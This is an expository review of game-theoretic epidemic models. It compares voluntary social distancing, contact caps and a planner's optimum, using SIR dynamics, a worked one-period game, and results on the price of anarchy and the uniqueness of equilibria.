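# Caps on social contact and voluntary behaviour in epidemic games: how much welfare is lost when individuals choose for themselves

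## What is being compared when a planner caps social contact?

An epidemic game is a mathematical model in which people choose how much contact to have while an infectious disease spreads, and their combined choices determine how far it spreads. Contact lets people work, study and see their families, but it also exposes them to infection, so even purely self-interested people will cut back when enough others are ill. Much of the literature compares the result of these private choices with what a planner, usually a government, would choose for the whole population. A cap is an intermediate case in which the planner sets an upper limit on contact and people choose freely below it.

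The subject is older than Covid-19 but became a practical concern in 2020. By 10 April of that year, almost half of the world's population lived under strong restrictions (Elie, Hubert and Turinici, *Contact rate epidemic control of COVID-19*, 2020). People were also changing their habits voluntarily. In their review of the field, *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision-making* (2021), Huang and Zhu give this kind of independence as a reason for using game theory, since people may not comply with official protocols and are mostly self-interested.

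A government will overestimate the benefit of its restrictions if it compares them with an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour voluntarily. In *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies*, Plank, Sushames and colleagues (2025) instead measure the benefit of intervention against the response they expect from people acting on their own.

### The epidemic

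Most of these games build on the SIR model, which W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick introduced in 1927. People start out susceptible (S), may become infected (I), and then recover and stay immune (R). Let S, I and R be the shares of the population in each state, and let a be the contact rate on a scale where normal life equals 1. The version that Plank and colleagues use then amounts to:

dS/dt = −βa²SI

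dI/dt = βa²SI − γI

dR/dt = γI

A new infection requires a susceptible person to meet an infected one, so the infection rate is proportional to the product SI. β sets how fast the disease passes between them at normal contact. γ is the recovery rate, which is one fifth per day if infections last five days on average. Contact is squared because a meeting takes two people. If everybody halves their activity, meetings fall to a quarter.

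Elie and colleagues, and Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, instead make transmission proportional to the population's contact rate, so halving the rate halves transmission. A contact rate of one half can therefore mean different things in different papers.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and behaves normally. An infected person passes the disease on at rate β for an average time of 1/γ, so here R0 equals β/γ. With β at 0.6 per day and an average infection of five days, R0 is 3. As people become immune or reduce their contacts, the number of new infections per case falls to R0 × a² × S. Infections grow while this effective number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

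Less contact can bring the effective reproduction number down to 1. With R0 at 3 and nobody yet immune, everyone would have to cut contact to about 0.58 of normal, since 0.58 squared is about a third. But growth resumes if contact then returns to normal. Immunity has a more lasting effect. At normal contact, infections fall once the susceptible share S is below 1/R0, so the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/R0. That is a third of the population when R0 is 1.5 and two thirds when R0 is 3.

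In a model with no vaccine and no prospect of eradicating the disease, contact must eventually return to normal. Plank and colleagues point out that total infections must then end up above the herd immunity threshold. Behaviour can still change how far above it they go and how many people are ill at once. If nobody reacts, infections go well past the threshold because many people are still infectious when the population reaches it. Schnyder and colleagues derive an equation for r, the share of people who ever catch the disease. When contact is constant and almost everyone starts out susceptible, the equation reduces to r = 1 − e^(−R0 × r). This gives an r of about 58% for an R0 of 1.5 and 94% for an R0 of 3, compared with thresholds of 33% and 67%.

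### Private choice

The model becomes a game when people choose a for themselves, weighing the cost of infection against the cost of reducing contact. Plank and colleagues assign an average cost k to each infection and a daily cost of c₁(1 − a) + c₂(1 − a)² to reduced contact. For New Zealand in 2020, they estimate c₁ at 46 and c₂ at 36 New Zealand dollars per person per day. Halving one's activity then costs 32 dollars a day, and giving it up entirely costs 82. Their estimates for the cost of one infection range from 6,500 to 12,000 dollars. The squared term makes each further cut in activity cost more than the last, which seems reasonable if people give up the contacts they value least first.

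How much a person should cut social contact depends on how many others are infected, which depends on what everyone else does. In *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, Reluga (2010) therefore made a person's payoff depend on both their own strategy and the population's average strategy. He treated the two as independent because one person in a very large population barely affects the average. Games of this kind, with so many players that each responds only to the average, are called mean-field games.

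A Nash equilibrium in such a game is a strategy that is a best response when everybody else uses it too. Elie and colleagues split this definition into two conditions. First, given the course of the epidemic, nobody can do better by choosing a different contact rate. Second, if everybody adopts the equilibrium contact rate, the epidemic follows that same course. When people can adjust their contact from day to day, the equilibrium is a path of contact rates over time, and the same two conditions apply.

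This definition doesn't require the outcome to be good or anyone to have agreed to it. It assumes that people in the model know the present state and future course of the epidemic and adjust their behaviour at once. Plank and colleagues describe this as a major abstraction and use the equilibrium as a guide to how large the private response might be.

### The planner

The planner in these models minimises the population's total cost or, equivalently, maximises its total welfare. In *Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing* (2020), the planner chooses contact rates to maximise the welfare of susceptible, infected and recovered people, weighted by each group's share of the population and added up over the whole period. Plank and colleagues' planner minimises the cost of all infections plus the cost of all the contact that people give up. Because lost contact counts as a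 cost alongside illness, the social optimum is usually not the outcome with the fewest infections.

Papers differ in what the planner can control. Plank and colleagues assume that the planner cannot tell who is susceptible and who is infected, and must set one activity level for everybody. In *Mean Field Game Approach to Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions in a Social Structure model* (Bremaud, Giraud and Ullmo, 2024), the planner can set separate levels for young people, adults and retired people in schools, workplaces, households and the wider community. A planner with more controls can reach a better optimum, so two papers could report different gaps between private choice and the optimum partly because their planners have different powers.

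Total cost in a Nash equilibrium is never lower than the planner's minimum, because a planner who controls everybody's choices could always have them do what they would have done anyway. *Stochastic Graphon Games* (2019) makes this point for games with a continuum of players. The usual measure of the loss, the price of anarchy, is the ratio of the two costs. The two costs can be equal. When Plank and colleagues set R0 at 3 and the cost of an infection at only 2,000 dollars, neither self-interested people nor the planner cut contact at all. Small cuts make little difference to an epidemic that spreads so easily, and for such a mild disease large cuts cost more than they save.

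### Four outcomes

Putting these pieces together gives four outcomes to compare:

- In the no-response outcome, contact stays at its normal level throughout. Bremaud and colleagues call this "business as usual".
- Under voluntary behaviour, people choose for their own benefit with no cap, and the result is a Nash equilibrium.
- In a capped equilibrium people also choose for their own benefit, but nobody may go above the planner's limit. This too is a Nash equilibrium, of a game with fewer options.
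- At the social optimum, everyone has the amount of contact that minimises total cost.

The difference between the no-response outcome and voluntary behaviour can be large. In *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models*, Buckley and Vladimirsky (2025) simulate 100 days of a disease whose survivors lose their immunity after 90 days on average. If nobody reacts, infections peak at 49.6% of the population and 2.08% of people die. If everybody follows the Nash equilibrium, infections peak at 27% and 1.42% die, even though everyone in the model cares only about themselves. This is one choice of parameters, but it illustrates why the no-response outcome is a poor estimate of what happens without a policy.

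Capped equilibria are of interest because most governments cannot reach the optimum. Bremaud and Ullmo (2022), in *A social structure description of epidemics propagation with the mean field game*, argue that a government largely cannot control each individual's detailed behaviour, especially in a democracy, and that coordinating it would itself be a burden even where it was technically feasible. They therefore model a lockdown as a lower maximum on people's willingness to have contact, and let people choose for themselves within that limit.

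A cap sets only an upper limit on contact, so people remain free to have less. Without a lockdown, each person in Bremaud and colleagues' model can choose any level of willingness for contact between a floor (the greatest effort one could expect of them) and 1. A lockdown lowers the top of this range but not the floor. In the lockdown that does best in their main simulation, the top falls to 0.72 of normal for contacts in the community. Young people, who risk little from the disease, go up to the limit. Adults mostly do the same, while retired people choose to stay below it most of the time. The same cap therefore changes some people's behaviour a good deal and has no direct effect on others', so to predict what it will do, one has to know what people would have chosen without it.

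### A game with one choice per person

A game small enough to solve by hand contains all four outcomes. Each person chooses a contact rate a once, anywhere between 0 (no contact) and 1 (normal life). Cutting contact costs (1 − a)². The expected cost of infection is a × A, where A is the average contact of everybody else. This product has the same motive as the squared contact rate in the SIR equations above, namely that a meeting takes two people. The population is very large, so no single person's choice changes A. Each person's total cost is

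(1 − a)² + aA.

If nobody responds to the disease, a and A are both 1. The loss from reduced contact is then 0 and the loss from infection is 1, so the total loss is 1.

Now let people choose for themselves. A person takes A as given and looks for the a with the lowest cost. The slope of the cost with respect to a is −2(1 − a) + A, and setting it to zero gives the best reply:

a = 1 − A/2.

A person's best level of contact falls as others' contact rises. If everybody else lives normally, the best reply is 1/2. But if everybody reasons that way, A is 1/2 and the best reply is 3/4. The best reply to 3/4 is 5/8, and the best reply to 5/8 is 11/16. These replies converge to 2/3, the value that is a best reply to itself, found by solving a = 1 − a/2. At this equilibrium, the welfare loss is (1/3)² = 1/9 from reduced contact and (2/3)² = 4/9 from infection, for a total of 5/9, or about 0.56. There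 is no other equilibrium, because everybody faces the same A and there is only one best reply to it.

The planner chooses a for everybody at once, so A always equals a and the cost per person becomes

(1 − a)² + a².

The slope is now −2(1 − a) + 2a, which is zero at a = 1/2. The loss from reduced contact is then 1/4 and the loss from infection is 1/4, for a total of 1/2. The planner's calculation differs from a private person's only in the last term of the slope. A private person counts A, the risk that more contact brings to them, while the planner counts twice that amount, because more contact by everybody also raises the risk that each person poses to the rest.

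People would not keep to the planner's choice on their own. If everyone else keeps contact at 1/2, a person who raises theirs to 3/4 loses 1/16 from reduced contact and 3/8 from infection. The total loss is 7/16, or about 0.44, compared with 0.50 for staying at 1/2. Everyone has the same incentive, and when they all act on it, the population returns to 2/3, where each person loses 0.56.

Private choice lowers the cost in this game from 1 to 0.56, a reduction eight ninths as large as the most the planner could achieve. That fraction depends on the game's cost functions, so it is not evidence about real epidemics.

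Suppose next that the planner cannot set contact directly but can impose a cap, c. Each person still wants 1 − A/2, but takes c if 1 − A/2 is above the cap. When c is 2/3 or more, everybody still chooses 2/3. When c is below 2/3 and everybody else is at the cap, each person would prefer 1 − c/2, which is more than c, so everybody stops at c. The cost per person is then (1 − c)² + c².

| Cap | Contact chosen | Cost of reduced contact | Cost of infection | Total cost |
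|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A cap of 0.9 has no effect because people already want less contact than that, but an order to have exactly 0.9 would raise their contact and increase the cost to 0.82. A cap of 1/2 achieves the social optimum, because people who would like more contact all settle at the limit.

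Tightening the cap further increases the total loss. A cap gives the same total loss as voluntary behaviour when (1 − c)² + c² = 5/9, which simplifies to c² − c + 2/9 = 0 and has solutions 1/3 and 2/3. Caps between those values improve on voluntary behaviour, and caps below 1/3 are worse than no cap. At 1/3, the loss from infection is much smaller than it would be without a cap, but people give up so much contact that they are no better off. A cap of zero ends infection, but the total loss is as large as if people did nothing about the disease.

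The range of caps that help depends on the severity of the disease. If infection is four times as harmful, so that each person's cost is (1 − a)² + 4aA, then by the same steps the equilibrium is 1/3 and the optimum is 1/5. Caps between 1/15 and 1/3 now help, and a cap of 0.2, which did harm in the original game, is optimal. A planner who misjudges the severity could therefore choose a cap that has no effect, or one that is worse than no cap.

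The game leaves out time, immunity and differences between people. Everyone acts once, so nobody can wait to see whether infections rise, and less contact today does not reduce the number of people who are ill next week. Infection is purely a loss, whereas in the SIR model each recovery also moves the population towards the herd immunity threshold, and a strict cap may only postpone infections until it ends. Everyone in the game also weighs infection against contact in the same way, so a cap restricts either everybody or nobody. Bremaud and colleagues instead set the harm of infection for young people, adults and retired people in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100. With no cap, the young people in their model do not reduce their contact, while retired people reduce theirs as much as the model allows for much of the epidemic.

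## How do self-interested people choose their contacts as an epidemic unfolds?

In the small game above, everybody chose a contact rate once. In an epidemic, people choose again every day, and the best choice keeps changing. Someone deciding whether to go out today needs to know how many people are infected now and how much they would lose by catching the disease, which depends on how the rest of the epidemic unfolds.

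### What a person stands to lose

Mean-field models describe this loss with three values. V_S is the total utility (satisfaction, in arbitrary units) that a susceptible person can expect between now and a final date T if they choose their contacts as well as possible. V_I and V_R are the same totals for an infected person and a recovered person.

The daily utility behind these totals often takes a form that Fenichel, Castillo-Chavez and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Human Behavior in Epidemiological Models* (2011):

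u(c) = (bc − c²)^g − a

Here c is the number of contacts a day and a is a fixed daily cost of being ill (in the previous section, a stood for the contact rate). Utility rises with contact, peaks at c = b/2 and then falls, because people eventually have more company than they want. The exponent g, usually 0.25, sets the shape of the curve. *Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing*, Buckley and Vladimirsky and, more recently, *Partial health status observability and time horizon uncertainty* (2026) all set b to 10 for healthy people and 6 for infected people, so in normal times a healthy person has 5 contacts a day and an infected person has 3. The cost a is 0 for the healthy and 4 for the infected.

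With these numbers, a healthy person living normally gets 2.24 units a day and an infected person gets −2.27, a loss of about 4.5 units for each day of illness. Someone who is ill for ten days, a typical length in these models, loses 45 units, which is as much as a healthy person gets in 20 days.

*Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing* derives how the three values change over time. In the notation used here, its equations are:

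−dV_R/dt = u_R(5)

−dV_I/dt = u_I(3) + γ(V_R − V_I)

−dV_S/dt = the maximum over c of [u_S(c) − 3βcI(V_S − V_I)]

The minus signs appear because the remaining value falls as the final date approaches. A recovered person is immune, so they have 5 contacts and get a normal day's utility every day. An infected person can't speed up their recovery by staying at home, so they have 3 contacts. The term γ(V_R − V_I) is their daily chance of recovering times what they gain by recovering. Only susceptible people face a trade-off, because each of their contacts carries a chance 3βI of infection, which lowers their remaining value by V_S − V_I. The 3 is the number of contacts an infected person has.

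A susceptible person adds contacts until the next one is no longer worth its risk:

u_S′(c) = 3βI × (V_S − V_I)

The left side is the marginal benefit of one more contact, and the right side is the chance that this contact infects the person times their private loss from infection. As long as anybody is infected and infection causes a loss, the right side is above zero, so a susceptible person chooses fewer than 5 contacts.

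To see how strong the response is, take the β of 0.03 from that paper's main simulation, which implies an R0 of 4.5, and suppose that infection would cost a susceptible person 20 units. The condition then gives these choices:

| Share of population infected | Chance that one contact infects | Contacts chosen per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009% | 4.96 |
| 1% | 0.09% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.45% | 3.2 |
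| 10% | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

Only the product of the risk and the loss matters. If infection caused a loss of 40 units, people would already cut their contacts to 2.1 when 5% were infected.

The table uses a loss of 20, well below the 45 units that ten days of illness cost, because a susceptible person may well catch the disease later anyway. In a model with simpler costs, Schnyder and colleagues show that the loss from catching the disease today is exactly the full cost of an infection times the chance of otherwise escaping it for the rest of the epidemic. Suppose an infection costs 1,000 dollars and 20% of the population will never have it. When 80% are still susceptible, one in four of them will escape, so infection today costs a susceptible person an expected 250 dollars. When only 40% are susceptible, half of them will escape and the expected loss is 500 dollars. People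 who have avoided the disease therefore have more reason to keep avoiding it as the epidemic goes on.

The loss from becoming infected can also depend on how many others are ill. In Buckley and Vladimirsky's model, an infected person's daily risk of death is 0.1% while fewer than 15% of the population are infected, and it climbs to 0.2% as infections pass 25% and hospitals fill. Death carries a penalty of 100 units, so the higher risk makes infection worse at the peak than before or after it.

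### Forward and backward in time

Today's choice depends on V_S − V_I. That difference depends on how many people will be infected next month, which depends on what everybody does today. The calculation therefore has to run in two directions. The SIR equations run forward from today, because the present number of infections is known. All three values are zero at T, when there is no time left to enjoy, so their equations run backward from T.

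*Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing* starts with a guess at everybody's contacts over the whole period and computes the epidemic that would follow. It then works backward through that epidemic to find the best choice at each date. Those choices replace the guess, and the two steps repeat until the contacts stop changing, which gives a Nash equilibrium. Reluga avoids this repetition by running all the equations backward from possible end states of the epidemic and searching for the one that leads back to the actual starting point.

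Both methods rely on the foresight that any such equilibrium assumes, and Buckley and Vladimirsky doubt that most people have it.

Some of the behaviour late in a simulated epidemic may be a product of how the modeller ends it. If all values are zero at T, illness after T is not counted. Ten days before the end, being infected rather than recovered then lowers a person's value by 28 units instead of 45, and on the last day nobody has a reason to be careful, however many people are infected. Reluga instead ends with the vaccination of everyone who is still susceptible, and counts the remaining illness of those who are sick on that date. *Partial health status observability and time horizon uncertainty* points out that the penalties at the end depend on how one interprets the planning horizon.

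As in any mean-field game, each person takes the epidemic as given, because their own choice has no effect on it. This is an approximation, and Huang and Zhu warn that it is poor when the population is small or when few people in a large community are infected. It is therefore least reliable around the first few cases, when one person's behaviour might decide whether there is an outbreak.

Cutting contacts can also protect a person much less when everybody else does the same. In Buckley and Vladimirsky's model, the chance that a contact is with an infected person equals infected people's share of all contacts. Suppose that 10% of the population are infected, with 3 contacts a day each, and the rest are susceptible, with 5 each. One contact in 16 is then with an infected person. A susceptible person who alone cuts their contacts from 5 to 2 reduces their risk by 60%. If all susceptible people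 do so, however, the total number of contacts falls while infected people keep their 3 each. One contact in seven is then with an infected person, so each susceptible person's risk falls by only 9%. *Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing* instead lets the total number of meetings shrink when people withdraw, so the same cut by all susceptible people reduces each one's risk by the full 60%.

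### The course of the epidemic

People typically live almost normally early on, when there are few infections. As infections rise, susceptible people cut their contacts, most sharply around the peak, and as infections fall they gradually return to normal. In the main simulation of *Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing*, the wave has a lower peak than it would without this reaction, and a longer tail because more people are still susceptible after the peak. Under every set of parameters the paper reports, fewer people catch the disease in total than if nobody had reacted.

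Behaviour can reverse a prediction of the ordinary SIR model. If people stay infectious for 50 days instead of 10, infections rise faster in the ordinary model because each case has longer to infect others. In equilibrium, they rise more gradually because a longer illness is worse and people try harder to avoid it.

Models differ on when people start to reduce contact. In Reluga's game, nobody does so until part-way into the epidemic, and everybody stops before it has died out. With the Fenichel utility, susceptible people are slightly cautious from the first day to almost the last. The difference comes from how much utility people lose when they first cut contact slightly. The Fenichel curve is flat at its top, so going from 5 contacts to 4.9 loses almost no utility, and even a tiny risk justifies it. In Reluga's game, the first small cut already loses an appreciable amount of utility, so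 people wait until the risk is large enough to justify it. The linear cost term that Plank and colleagues estimate for New Zealand has the same effect.

Papers also disagree slightly about when people are most cautious. In Schnyder and colleagues' solution, people reduce their activity in proportion to the number infected, so they are most cautious exactly at the peak. The model assumes that people don't know whether they are susceptible, so everyone reduces their activity. As the epidemic proceeds, those still susceptible have more to lose from infection, but any one person is less likely to be susceptible, and these two effects cancel. If people know their status and only the susceptible hold back, only the first effect remains, and caution is greatest slightly after the peak.

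Schnyder and colleagues find that the effect of voluntary caution depends on R0 and the cost of an infection. With an R0 of 4, an infection has to cost about 59 units in their model before caution has much effect on the peak, and about 139 before it does much to reduce the total number of infections. For comparison, cutting transmission enough to keep the number of infected people constant from the outset costs 9 units per infectious period. Once infection is very costly, doubling its cost roughly halves both the peak and the number of infections beyond the herd immunity threshold.

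In Reluga's model, equilibrium distancing without a vaccine never saves more than 30% of the cost of an infection per person, and it saves most when R0 is around 2. The prospect of a vaccine makes distancing more worthwhile, and if one is due soon enough, people start distancing earlier and continue until it arrives.

### From numerical solutions to proofs

Economists were studying self-interested behaviour in epidemics well before these models. Geoffard and Philipson used a model without recovery in *Rational Epidemics and Their Control* (1996) to show that a policy meant to reduce HIV could increase it, because people might respond by taking more risks. In *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021), Carnehl, Fukuda and Kos credit Reluga and Fenichel and colleagues with bringing explicit preventive choices into the SIR model. Both relied on numerical solutions. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Public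 Avoidance Behavior during Epidemics Using Game Theory* (2012), Chen divided time into periods and found conditions under which each period has only one equilibrium for a given number of infections. He did not establish whether the path of the whole epidemic is also unique.

If a game has several equilibria, a computer will usually find only one, and the apparent loss from private choice relative to a planner's may depend on which one. Carnehl and colleagues make this point about the many pandemic papers that compare policies numerically without showing that their equilibria are unique.

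Their own model is simple enough for a proof. They fix the private loss from infection at a constant L. A susceptible person chooses a degree of distancing d between 0 and 1 and pays a daily cost of (h/2)d². The best choice is

d = βLI/h,

or complete isolation if this comes to more than 1. Because L is fixed, today's choice depends only on today's infections and the backward calculation drops out. The SIR equations can run forward from the starting point, and they have only one solution. The equilibrium therefore exists, is unique, and has everybody behaving alike. If the disease spreads at all, infections have a single peak, and both the peak and the total are lower than if nobody reacted.

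In Carnehl and colleagues' model, infections grow at the outset only if the disease is neither too weakly nor too strongly transmissible. If being infected is as bad as 100 days of complete isolation, the illness lasts five days, and 1% of the population is infected at the start, their formula implies that infections grow only when R0 is between about 1.1 and 8.9. Above that range, people isolate so strongly that infections fall from the first day, although a more transmissible disease still infects more people in the end. For similar reasons, a measure that makes each contact safer, such as wearing masks, can raise the peak by making people less careful, though it still reduces total infections. Making distancing easier lowers both the peak and the total. Carnehl and colleagues stress that masks raise the peak only for some parameter values, and they cite evidence that mask mandates reduced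 Covid-19 cases in the United States.

The analysis is much harder when L is the true difference V_S − V_I and changes over time. Carnehl and colleagues can then show only that the epidemic lies between two epidemics in which L is fixed, one at its lowest possible value and one at its highest. These bounds limit where an equilibrium can lie but don't rule out several equilibria. Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, prove that an equilibrium exists in a game where people in several groups choose both their contacts and their rate of vaccination. The game's forward and backward equations always have a solution, in which people vaccinate up to some date and then stop.

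### A game with exactly one equilibrium

*Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026) gives the cleanest recent proof that the equilibrium is unique when V_S changes. In its model, people are either susceptible or permanently infected, and the game ends on a known date when a perfect vaccine removes all further risk. An infection costs 1. Risk falls in proportion to spending on distancing and reaches zero at 1/m per unit of time, so the larger m is, the less spending is needed to be safe.

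The only equilibrium is to do nothing at first and then, from a certain date, isolate completely until the vaccine arrives. This follows from the same weighing of benefit against risk as before. Because each unit of protection costs the same, people buy either none or all of it, and they start when I × (loss from infection) reaches 1/m. Someone who will isolate for the remaining time x has x/m still to pay, so catching the disease now costs them 1 − x/m. The switch therefore comes when

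I = 1/(m − x).

Nobody recovers, so the risk never falls, and isolation that is worthwhile once remains worthwhile.

In one of their examples, m is 6, the vaccine arrives after 6 units of time, and 2% of the population are infected at the start. People wait until about 32% are infected and then isolate for the last 2.9 units of time. The average cost per person, including the cost of isolation, is about 0.65 times the cost of an infection, compared with 0.89 times if nobody isolates. Distancing achieves little if the vaccine is too far off. For example, when an infection costs 1,000 dollars and complete safety costs 10 dollars a week, distancing reduces the total cost significantly only if the vaccine comes within about 100 weeks.

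Olson and Reluga prove uniqueness by showing that the value of being susceptible at the outset falls as the wait for the vaccine gets longer. Each waiting time therefore matches one starting value, and each starting value leads to one strategy. They also find that the equilibrium is the social optimum among strategies in which people wait and then isolate. A small change in the date when others start to isolate affects the number infected only after that date, and by then each person is isolating and no longer at risk.

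This proof does not settle the question for the SIR model, because it depends on a risk that never declines, whereas infections in an SIR epidemic rise and then fall. It also assumes constant infection costs, no discounting of the future, a known end date and distancing costs that rise linearly. In most of the models above, distancing costs rise more and more steeply, so the best choice changes continuously and the method does not apply directly. Reluga conjectured in 2010 that his SIR game has a unique equilibrium, and Olson and Reluga still describe a general proof as an open problem.

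Schnyder and colleagues obtain a unique equilibrium in an SIR game, but their result requires a constant infection cost, a vaccine that arrives only after the epidemic is over, and a distancing cost that everyone bears, susceptible or not. Olson and Reluga consider the last assumption mathematically convenient but debatable.

In some games the equilibrium may not be unique. In all the models in this section, a person's enjoyment of contact depends only on how much of it they have, but in real life a restaurant or a party is worth less when nobody else goes. McAdams showed in *Nash SIR* (2020) that an epidemic game with this feature can have several equilibria, since people have more reason to stay at home when others do and more reason to go out when others go out. The same disease could then produce a cautious population or a careless one, and a single figure for the loss from private choice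 would not describe both.

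## Why does individual choice usually produce too much contact?

In the one-period game above, the planner counted twice as much infection risk as a private person did. When an epidemic unfolds over time, private choices can also go wrong because people who are already infected have no risk of their own left to weigh, and because each infection leads to others later. In all three cases, part of the harm from a person's contacts, called the infection externality, falls on somebody else.

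### The planner's problem

*Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing*, by Samuel Cho, sets the planner's conditions beside the individual's. Cho's planner can tell who is susceptible, infected or recovered, and picks a contact rate for each group at every date to maximise

∫ [S u_S(c_S) + I u_I(c_I) + R u_R(c_R)] dt

from the start of the epidemic to the final date T. The disease is the same as before, with new infections at a rate of βc_S c_I SI.

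Cho solves this with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard method for choosing the best path over time. The method gives each group a shadow value. λ_S is the amount by which the population's total remaining utility would rise if it had one more susceptible person, and λ_I and λ_R are the same for an infected and a recovered person. They correspond to the values V_S, V_I and V_R that guide private choices. For infected people, the private and social equations are:

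−dV_I/dt = u_I(3) + γ(V_R − V_I)

−dλ_I/dt = u_I(c_I) + γ(λ_R − λ_I) − βc_S c_I S(λ_S − λ_I)

The last term is the infection externality. An infected person infects βc_S c_I S others per day, and each of those infections lowers the population's welfare by λ_S − λ_I. The private equation lacks this term because a self-interested person loses nothing by passing the disease on.

The conditions for the best contact rates then compare as follows:

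| Group | Private choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | u_S′(c_S) = 3βI(V_S − V_I) | u_S′(c_S) = c_I βI(λ_S − λ_I) |
| Infected | u_I′(c_I) = 0 | u_I′(c_I) = c_S βS(λ_S − λ_I) |
| Recovered | u_R′(c_R) = 0 | u_R′(c_R) = 0 |

Recovered people are immune and infect nobody, so the planner leaves them at 5 contacts a day. For susceptible people, the individual's and the planner's conditions have the same form, but the planner counts the loss to everybody. The conditions differ most for infected people, who keep adding contacts until the next one is worth nothing to them, which happens at 3 a day. The planner stops earlier, when the value of the next contact equals the harm it does to susceptible people.

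This comparison is the core of Cho's proof that infected people always have more contact than is socially optimal. If the right-hand side of the planner's condition is above zero, the marginal utility of contact must be above zero too, so c_I must be below 3. The proof therefore also requires that neither λ_S − λ_I nor c_S is zero before T. Both shadow values are zero at T, but a healthy day is worth more than a day of illness, so λ_S is above λ_I just before T, and Cho argues that the two are never equal at any earlier time. The usual utility curve is infinitely steep at zero contacts, so the planner always leaves susceptible people some contact. Cho gives a separate argument for curves without this property. If completely isolating susceptible people were ever the best choice, the reasons for it would keep growing until T, which is impossible because λ_S − λ_I is zero at T.

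In Cho's main simulation, an infected person who lives normally among susceptible people infects 4.5 of them. Each loses about 45 units of utility over ten days of illness, so the total harm is around 200 units, before counting anyone they infect in turn. The infected person would lose about 12 units by avoiding nearly all contact for ten days. When almost everybody is susceptible and the final date is far off, the planner's condition gives about 0.016 contacts a day for an infected person, or one every two months. Susceptible people can then live normally, because they meet hardly anyone who could infect them.

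In this model, infected people have too much contact under free choice. Susceptible people have less contact than they would at the social optimum, because they are protecting themselves from infected people whom the planner would have kept at home.

Infection needs both a susceptible and an infected person, so only one of the two has to stay away, and the infected are usually the smaller group. Cho also simulates an epidemic in which 70% of the population are infected at the outset. The planner then isolates the susceptible first, because this loses less utility, and switches to isolating the infected once there are fewer of them. Complete isolation lowers a healthy person's utility by 2.24 units a day and an infected person's by 1.73. Among 100 people, isolating the 30 who are susceptible therefore reduces total utility by 67 units a day, while isolating the 70 who are infected reduces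 it by 121.

### When people do not know that they are infected

Cho's optimum requires telling the infected from the susceptible, which Cho notes was hard for Covid-19 because tests were scarce. People may not know their own status either. In a preliminary extension, Cho adds an incubation period during which people who have caught the disease feel healthy. The longer it lasts, the less people distance themselves, because anyone who feels healthy may already have caught the disease, in which case caution no longer protects them. The epidemic spreads more slowly but infects more people in the end. If people can also pass the disease on before they have symptoms, those who unknowingly carry it infect many others.

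In Plank and colleagues' main model, people choose one level of activity regardless of whether they are susceptible, infected or recovered. When people can act on their status, the voluntary response is stronger and its total cost comes closer to the planner's. The planner still sets one level for everybody in this comparison, so individuals use information about their status that the planner does not.

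### When control is costly

A planner who could set everybody's contacts for free is, as Cho admits, far from realistic. Quarantine and incentives to stay at home use up resources, and people generally dislike having an authority decide for them. Cho therefore subtracts a penalty from the planner's objective,

½k × [S(c_S − c_S*)² + I(c_I − c_I*)² + R(c_R − c_R*)²],

where the starred rates are what people would choose in equilibrium. With k at zero, the planner reaches the original optimum. With a very large k, the planner leaves people where they are.

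In simulations that start with 30% of the population infected, Cho tries k at 0.4, 0.7 and 1. As k rises, the planner lets infected people have more contact. For all three values, though, control of the infected matters most after the peak. The condition for an infected person's contact rate, which follows from Cho's objective, is now

u_I′(c_I) + k(3 − c_I) = c_S βS(λ_S − λ_I).

The right-hand side is proportional to c_S. Around the peak, susceptible people avoid contact, so an infected person who goes out meets few of them. After the peak, susceptible people return to their normal lives, and the same outing does more harm.

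Cho's second reason is that fewer people are infected after the peak, so controlling them takes fewer resources. This reason seems weaker, because the resources needed for control and the infections it prevents both rise in proportion to the number of infected people, so that number does not appear in the condition above. The result also depends on the assumption that changing behaviour is equally hard at all times. Cho notes that distancing may be easier to arrange at the peak, when public attention is greatest, and harder once the disease seems to have gone.

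### When the gap is largest

Cho measures the gap by dividing the planner's total utility by the total in equilibrium, so a price of anarchy of 1 means no loss. Starting from the main simulation and changing one parameter at a time, Cho finds that it rises when:

- people take longer to recover, which has the largest effect (with very slow recovery, utility is 45% lower than it could be);
- each day of illness is more unpleasant;
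- the disease is more transmissible, although the effect levels off and the loss is only around 11% even for unreasonably high transmissibility.

The price of anarchy is highest when infected people are moderately active and would choose about 2.5 contacts a day. If illness keeps them in bed, they infect few others, and if it barely affects them, they infect many, but the people they infect lose less by being ill.

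Cho concludes that public intervention would be most effective against diseases with these features. Voluntary caution also slows the epidemic most when the illness is long, so free choice can be much better than no reaction and still be far from the optimum.

### What "suboptimal" means

Modellers call an equilibrium suboptimal when total utility is lower, or total cost higher, than it could be, given a stated rule for adding up people's gains and losses. Cho weights everyone's utility equally, while Plank and colleagues add up costs in a population of identical people.

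Rational people can still have too much contact, since everyone in a Nash equilibrium is already making their own best reply. An infected person with 3 contacts a day may understand the epidemic correctly, and more information would not change their behaviour unless they cared about the people they might infect.

It also doesn't imply that everybody would be better off at the optimum. In Cho's model, people who are infected at the outset would be worse off. Under free choice, the later course of the epidemic makes no difference to them. The planner takes about 12 units from each of them and gives them nothing in return. Those who gain would otherwise have caught the disease. Cho mentions quarantine and paid sick leave as ways to reduce infected people's contacts, but only sick leave compensates them.

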